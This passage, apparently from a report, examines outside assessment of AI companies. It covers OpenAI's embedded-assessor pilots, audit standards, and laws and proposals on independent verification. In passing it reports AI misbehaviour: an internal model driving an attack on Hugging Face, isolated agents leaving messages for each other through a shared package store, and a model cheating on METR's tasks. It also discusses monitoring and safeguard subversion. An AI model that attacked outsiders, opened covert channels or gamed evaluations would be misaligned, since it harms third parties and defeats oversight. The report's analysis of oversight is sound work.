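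| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, and what do they leave out? | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What can the inner workings of models reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work goes on |

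METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results it achieves and can also teach it to cheat. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first visit lasts six weeks from early December, and it intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027. The second visit should include information on how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model, which is closer to what a hazard analyst would examine. Neither organisation could have finished its assessment by early December 2026, so it is too soon to judge the programme by its results.

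Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks. METR takes no fee either, while Apollo usually charges one. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offered to compensate all its outside assessors and never made payment depend on the results.

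Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work is just as useful to OpenAI, which gets specialist skills from outside, but both points give the public less reason to treat Goodfire's findings as a check on the company.

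### Scope, staff and disputes

Each engagement begins with an agreed scope. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment it had agreed to was "less expansive".

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. These grounds are broad enough to cover much of what an assessor might want to see, so a public list of refusals is valuable.

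OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team in advance, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks before giving someone access to unreleased models, but a company could also use its power of approval to keep out a known critic. An assessor would do well to ask for written reasons when the company rejects someone.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce can therefore bypass managers who may be embarrassed by a finding, although the people who make the final decision are still part of OpenAI's governance.

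OpenAI's announced rules also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually requires someone to wait before moving between an assessor and a company it has assessed, or to a competitor. The wait removes a reason to please OpenAI and makes an assessor less likely to take trade secrets to a rival. CNA reported that AI companies worry embedded staff could do this.

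### What assessors may publish

OpenAI's terms have become more open since 2025. The sample contract it published that year required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and classed its own terms as confidential.

Under the new agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. It can also describe the conditions it worked under, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot.

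These are substantial protections. An assessor could publish an embarrassing conclusion and state that OpenAI had removed the evidence for it. Readers would have to take the conclusion on trust, but they would know it existed. The rule against removing unfavourable findings is harder to enforce, because an embarrassing fact about unreleased technology is often also confidential.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with one severe restriction: it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Transluce could report similar behaviour in such a model to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full findings, but not to the public. In this respect, its terms are stricter than METR's were in August.

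### Interviews and attestation

The interview rules would probably matter most to a hazard analyst. OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio.

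Apollo also cannot publish an employee's claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if a researcher says that engineers often switch off a monitor to save time, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for gaps in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Attestation has some advantages over one employee's account. The employee may be mistaken, and the company is answerable for a formal statement that turns out to be false. METR relied on something similar in its early reviews of Anthropic, when the company confirmed a checklist of assumptions. But an assessor that asks for an attestation also reveals what it has heard, and in a small team, managers might easily guess who said it.

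This could defeat much of the purpose of a hazard analysis. The member of the imagined release committee who kept quiet about their doubts might tell an outsider in private, but probably not if the outsider had to ask the company to confirm the story. If no document recorded the doubts, the assessor would have no other way to establish them.

### Testing models and analysing a company

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These resemble claims in a safety case, and OpenAI described its first assessments as a complement to its safety cases. A hazard analyst would instead begin by looking for dangers that the safety case had failed to address.

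Transluce and METR come closer to this, since both will look for things that OpenAI's tests missed, but they are still looking for bad behaviour by models. Even if all of Apollo's claims were true and every test were good, a committee could still release a dangerous model because it misread a summary. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

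That omission is awkward given the allegations against OpenAI. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have a good answer to them, but tests of its models can't settle the matter.

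The attack shows what a control structure might add. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages and found they could leave messages for each other there. As METR understood it, the store was not designed to keep its users apart. An analyst who diagrammed every connection between the agents might have asked about this one. The diagram would also have led the analyst to ask who would find out if an agent started attacking an outside company. Both questions are easy to think of in hindsight, though, and an analyst could have left the package store off the diagram, just as OpenAI overlooked it.

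### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Much of the reaction to the November agreements was about Altman's pledge. Transluce has largely settled the argument by saying that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

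The usefulness of Slack access depends on the task. METR can study a training run from its transcripts, and private messages between engineers would add little to most of Goodfire's work. For a hazard analysis, those messages could be essential, because engineers may use them to complain about a deadline or mention a shortcut that no formal document records. Von Arx made a similar point about interviews, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots".

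Mother Jones objected that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say over so much of it or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms can be fair, since six people studying a model's behaviour for four months do not need the same things as a team reviewing tests for six weeks. But they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a restriction was necessary or the assessor negotiated badly.

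OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz agreed that the company had not met Altman's commitment, but still thought the assessors were credible and their questions worthwhile. Transluce's planned second visit will be an early sign of whether access is growing.

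METR's much broader access at Anthropic suggests that OpenAI's restrictions are not simply the price of letting outsiders in.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Before OpenAI announced the agreements, it fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report, and the stated reason for firing them was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

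Mowshowitz did not take a position on whether OpenAI was right to fire them. That is hard to judge without knowing what they shared and what rules applied. An employee who helps an outside investigator can break a legitimate confidentiality rule, but a company can use such a rule to punish someone for being too helpful.

All three criticised the November terms. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly, Boise State Public Radio reported. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week Balesni left. Balesni had asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers had lost their jobs and may have resented the company, but Transluce's description of its access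 supports their main complaint.

The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. An employee who wants to tell an assessor about a neglected safeguard now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders, and that OpenAI may learn of the conversation. OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating in writing what staff may tell an embedded assessor without permission, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

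## Proposals and laws on who may assess an AI company

Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated their own terms with assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed common rules for such assessments. Miles Brundage, who helped write the Codex analysis at OpenAI, has since founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all get more work if companies accepted the proposal.

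Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean verifying a company's claims about safety and security, and comparing its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Such an audit is not a hazard analysis, because the auditor starts from claims and standards and does not search systematically for new dangers.

The part of the proposal on what auditors should examine comes closer to hazard analysis. An auditor can be right about one model but wrong about the company, because the public product may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with wider permissions, or because somebody may relax a filter after the audit. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole, which is the kind of accident STPA was designed to find. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, who is responsible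 for what, and what incentives the people who wrote its documents had. An auditor who asked about incentives might well discover the launch manager's bonus in the imagined release committee. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

### Tests of independence and skill

Brundage and colleagues would not count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it is separate from the product teams. The lead auditor could not hold shares directly in the company. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, because many experts own such shares and excluding them might leave too few auditors. An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its revenue. Other professions typically cap this share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but there are so few frontier AI companies that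 the cap may have to be higher for AI auditors.

People who move between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new role. Someone who had recently left an AI company could still help with a narrow technical question, but could not lead the audit.

For a company that hires a consultancy to write its hazard analysis, the most relevant rule is a strict boundary between auditing and other services, such as consulting. Writing the analysis is consulting, so if the same firm then audited the company, it would be judging its own list of hazards and would have a reason to overlook omissions. A strict boundary could bar one firm from ever doing both jobs for the same client, or only require separate teams. Using two firms is safer, because two teams in one firm still share an employer that wants to keep the client.

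Brundage and colleagues are also uneasy about companies choosing their own auditors, which has caused repeated trouble in other industries. They do not think making the fee independent of the result is enough. They say insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry levy could pay instead, but they do not yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence about which works best. They want progress by the end of 2026.

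AVERI's funding shows how much opinions differ on what independence requires. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, whose donations METR refuses. Two of the AI Underwriting Company's staff co-wrote the paper, which gives particular attention to the idea that insurers could pay auditors.

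The proposal's minimum skills are deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of these, so a lead auditor could hire subcontractors while remaining responsible for the whole audit. The list does not name hazard analysis, although Brundage and colleagues want research on a safety case for a whole company that would draw on safety engineering. The omission is a weakness, because someone can be excellent at testing models without being trained to find a faulty reporting line.

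By one estimate, only a few hundred people work full-time on the safety evaluation of frontier AI, in specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Hazard analysts from aviation or nuclear power could add to that number and would be less likely to own shares in an AI company.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state how confident its readers can be. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

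| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader may believe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Staff may not do what the documents describe, and the company may have other, riskier systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on several systems, repeats some of the company's tests, reads records of decisions and interviews staff across departments | The company did what it claimed in the areas the auditor sampled | Problems may exist elsewhere, or the company may have kept up a deception |
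| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and the auditor would have noticed most concealment | A very sophisticated deception could succeed |
| AAL-4, very high | Uses several separate teams, checks the hardware and makes unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Someone may have invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

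They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million a year for the top two levels. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought investment might make both possible in 2027. METR's placement at Anthropic looks most like AAL-2, although its access to internal systems is in some ways closer to AAL-3.

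At AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor relies largely on what the company says, while at AAL-2, the next level up, most conclusions rest on evidence the auditor has gathered.

But the levels mainly describe how far to trust the auditor's conclusions, and a reader could easily mistake them for a measure of how safe the company is. Even at the higher levels, where the auditor can examine any area of concern, somebody still has to think to look for a danger the company left off its list.

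### AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators

Evaluation organisations including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The Forum has published a standard called AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay must not depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Evaluators must also be free to choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure.

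These rules would help an evaluator negotiate with a company that wanted to dictate the tests, because the evaluator could point to a common minimum. They are less useful to a reader who wants to know whether a disclosed conflict of interest is too serious. The people who wrote the standard are also the people it governs. This is common in a young profession, but they have little reason to adopt a rule that would exclude many of them.

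AEF-1 is about evaluation. A hazard analyst could adopt its rules on pay and disclosure unchanged, but would also need others, such as a right to interview staff in private.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release. Signatories are excused to the extent that they cannot find qualified assessors. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not.

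The exception is understandable because so few people do this work. But the stricter the definition of "qualified", the easier it is for a company to report that it found nobody. A company that wanted to avoid evaluation could start looking late, or offer terms that a good assessor would refuse.

The duty covers model evaluation, so a consultancy's analysis of a company's committees and reporting lines would presumably not satisfy it. An evaluator who tests the model is not certifying the company's hazard analysis.

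### California's three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a disclosure law that requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Outsiders can then compare a company's conduct, as far as they can see it, with what the company promised.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about assessors in September 2026. The stricter one, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state.

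Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not evaluate any process, control or assessment that it materially designed or developed for the company. A consultancy that wrote a company's hazard analysis therefore could not audit that analysis. It is less clear whether a facilitator who taught STPA to the company's staff and checked their entries could do so. That help could well count as materially developing the analysis, so a careful company would hire somebody else for the audit.

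Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, so whether an accounting firm counts as independent depends on those standards.

The rules on employment require anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit as an employee to wait 12 months before auditing it. They also bar auditors from looking for a job at the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban, so an auditor can accept a job there the day after finishing.

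An audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, including any specialised expertise, but the state does not test this before registering an auditor. The applicant supplies its operating procedure, any certificates and a description of up to 500 words, and the state publishes a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The auditor's report must disclose gaps in the evidence and access. These disclosures would be very useful to outsiders, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company.

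The other new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), concerns "independent verification organizations". These are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. State officials have until January 2028 to publish the criteria. A company may pay its verifier market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the verifier. No developer has to hire one, although in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place would be relevant but not conclusive.

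SB 813 comes closer to hazard analysis than AB 1405 does, because assessing risks could include searching for new ones, but it prescribes no method. It also does not expressly ban verifiers from judging their own earlier work. Officials could add such a ban to the criteria, and AB 1405's ban would apply whenever a verifier did a compliance audit.

An earlier version would have created a state commission and had the state develop safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of both in August but still considered a state framework premature. Newsom has since ordered officials to speed up the timetable, according to *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* by Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted this kind of verification across the United States.

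### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers each company is to have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

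The outsider's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a check of existing safeguards, so it would not cover a danger the company had never thought of, such as the one in the Nimrod, where the fuel valve and hot-air duct were both operating as intended.

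The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. A company could therefore hire the same consultancy to design its controls and then audit them, unless the company itself decided that the audit would not be independent.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work before the company has settled its standards. The timetable also leaves little time to negotiate access, which took Anthropic and METR five weeks to agree. Companies in a hurry will probably turn to assessors they already know, or accept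 a narrow scope.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would make audits compulsory for some developers. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

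Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, says the bill would license competing verifiers and hold them and the AI companies to one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unsound. The bill does not prescribe a testing method. A verifier could hardly judge whether mitigation was adequate without some kind of hazard analysis, either its own or the company's, so this standard leaves more room for hazard analysis than the accord does. The licensing rules would determine whether whoever wrote the company's analysis could also verify the company.

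A top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, however, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled and expected other states to follow California.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outsider's task | Could the author of a hazard analysis certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
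| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Model evaluation | Not directly at issue, since the evaluator tests models |
| California SB 53 | Law | None; it is a disclosure law | Not at issue |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Compliance check | No, though accountants follow their own standards |
| California SB 813 | Law; companies need not take part | Risk assessment by a method still to be chosen | Depends on criteria due by 2028 |
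| White House accord | Voluntary | Check that safeguards work | No clear bar |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Judgement on whether a company adequately mitigates catastrophic risk | Depends on the licensing rules |

None of these rules specifically requires a hazard analysis by an outside organisation, so a company that commissions one will, for now, have to decide for itself who should check it.

### The industry's own guidance

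The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body, distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment: confirming the developer's own work, testing a model by different methods, and supplying skills and staff that the developer lacks. A consultancy that writes a hazard analysis supplies skills, while one that certifies the analysis confirms the developer's work. A company that hires different firms for these two jobs needs two contracts, but it gets both the expertise and a credible check.

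The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on reviewing safety arguments comes close to hazard analysis. It says reviewers should ask whether a risk assessment covers the threats comprehensively, and that they need experience with structured safety arguments and "systems thinking to identify emergent vulnerabilities". These requirements describe a hazard analyst better than the minimum skills in Brundage and colleagues' proposal do. The Forum also warns that documents show how a company intended a system to work, which may differ from how it actually works.

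The guidance sets much looser requirements for when companies must use outside assessors. Developers choose the timing and depth of outside assessment, and the guidance does not cover wider auditing or compliance with regulation.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is about competence at model evaluation and has little to do with who counts as independent. It explains how a badly designed test can mislead. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks about 13 hours long, but lowered the estimate to about six hours after its reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. In a British government test of hacking ability, a tenfold increase in the amount of text that models could process improved their performance by up to 59%. An evaluator with no ties to the company could easily have got either result wrong.

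OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its coding tool. This is in some tension with the freedom to choose methods in AEF-1, although evaluators can add other tests. The playbook also recommends that evaluators report exactly what they tested and how they checked the result. Hazard analysts could usefully do the same by publishing the losses they considered, the kinds of staff they interviewed and the parts of the company they left out.

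### Whether to license private verifiers

Fathom's case for licensed verifiers begins with how little the public can find out. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who advises it, argued that people knew of the hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). They also argued that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents otherwise.

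Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a plan in which the government sets the outcomes that AI systems must achieve, and licensed private organisations compete to verify them. Companies that opt in get a trusted signal and clearer legal obligations. The plan spares legislators from writing technical rules that soon go out of date. Competition would also give the verifiers a reason to improve their methods, which matters because AI is difficult to test. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can produce different outputs, so one test is not enough, and a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

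Scholl thinks verifiers would instead compete on speed and price. If every verifier can grant the same approval, one that asks for more than the minimum will lose business. A government licence would not prevent this, since the credit rating agencies had government approval before the 2008 crisis. Penalties are not always large either. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few are left.

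Customers may not correct the problem either. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because their own building could burn. But the buyer of an AI service would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and might prefer a verifier that approves new features quickly.

Fathom's answer is that the government can revoke a licence. Like the fear of losing a reputation, this threat should work reasonably well for common failures but badly for rare catastrophes. Officials would need a way to find poor work earlier, such as the unannounced re-checks used in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and this body would be well suited to the task.

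Scholl's objection is persuasive for companies that mainly want a certificate. It applies less to a company that buys a hazard analysis for its own use, because that company has a reason to pick the firm that finds the most hazards. This is another argument for separating hazard analysis from certification, since a consultancy that sells both may learn to write analyses that are easy to certify. Neither side has direct evidence yet, because almost no licensed AI verifiers exist.

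### Whether voluntary assessment displaces regulation

Some critics consider even good voluntary assessment harmful. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations are useful only if a law makes companies act on the results. The writer knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed, and thinks evaluators have drawn money and attention away from the campaign for such laws. The essay also argues that companies should have to show that their models are safe, whereas evaluation leaves outsiders to show that they are dangerous.

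Readers replied that laws do exist, including California's and the EU's, and that evaluators helped get them passed. One said that regulating is easier when competent assessors are already at work, because legislators only have to make the existing practice compulsory.

Both sides can cite events from 2026. The FRONTIER Act would turn a voluntary practice into a duty, much as predicted in the reply. But California dropped its plan for safety standards and left verification optional, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that when Trump signed the accord, he said AI firms should police themselves. According to the accord, though, it may eventually make sense to put the same steps into law.

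The objection about the burden of proof is weaker against hazard analysis than against model evaluation. A company that commissions a hazard analysis has to show that it looked for the dangers and explain what it did about each one, so outsiders do not first have to prove that a model is dangerous. The company can still ignore the findings. Unless a law or regulator requires a response, the assessor can do little more than publish them, and only if the contract allows it.
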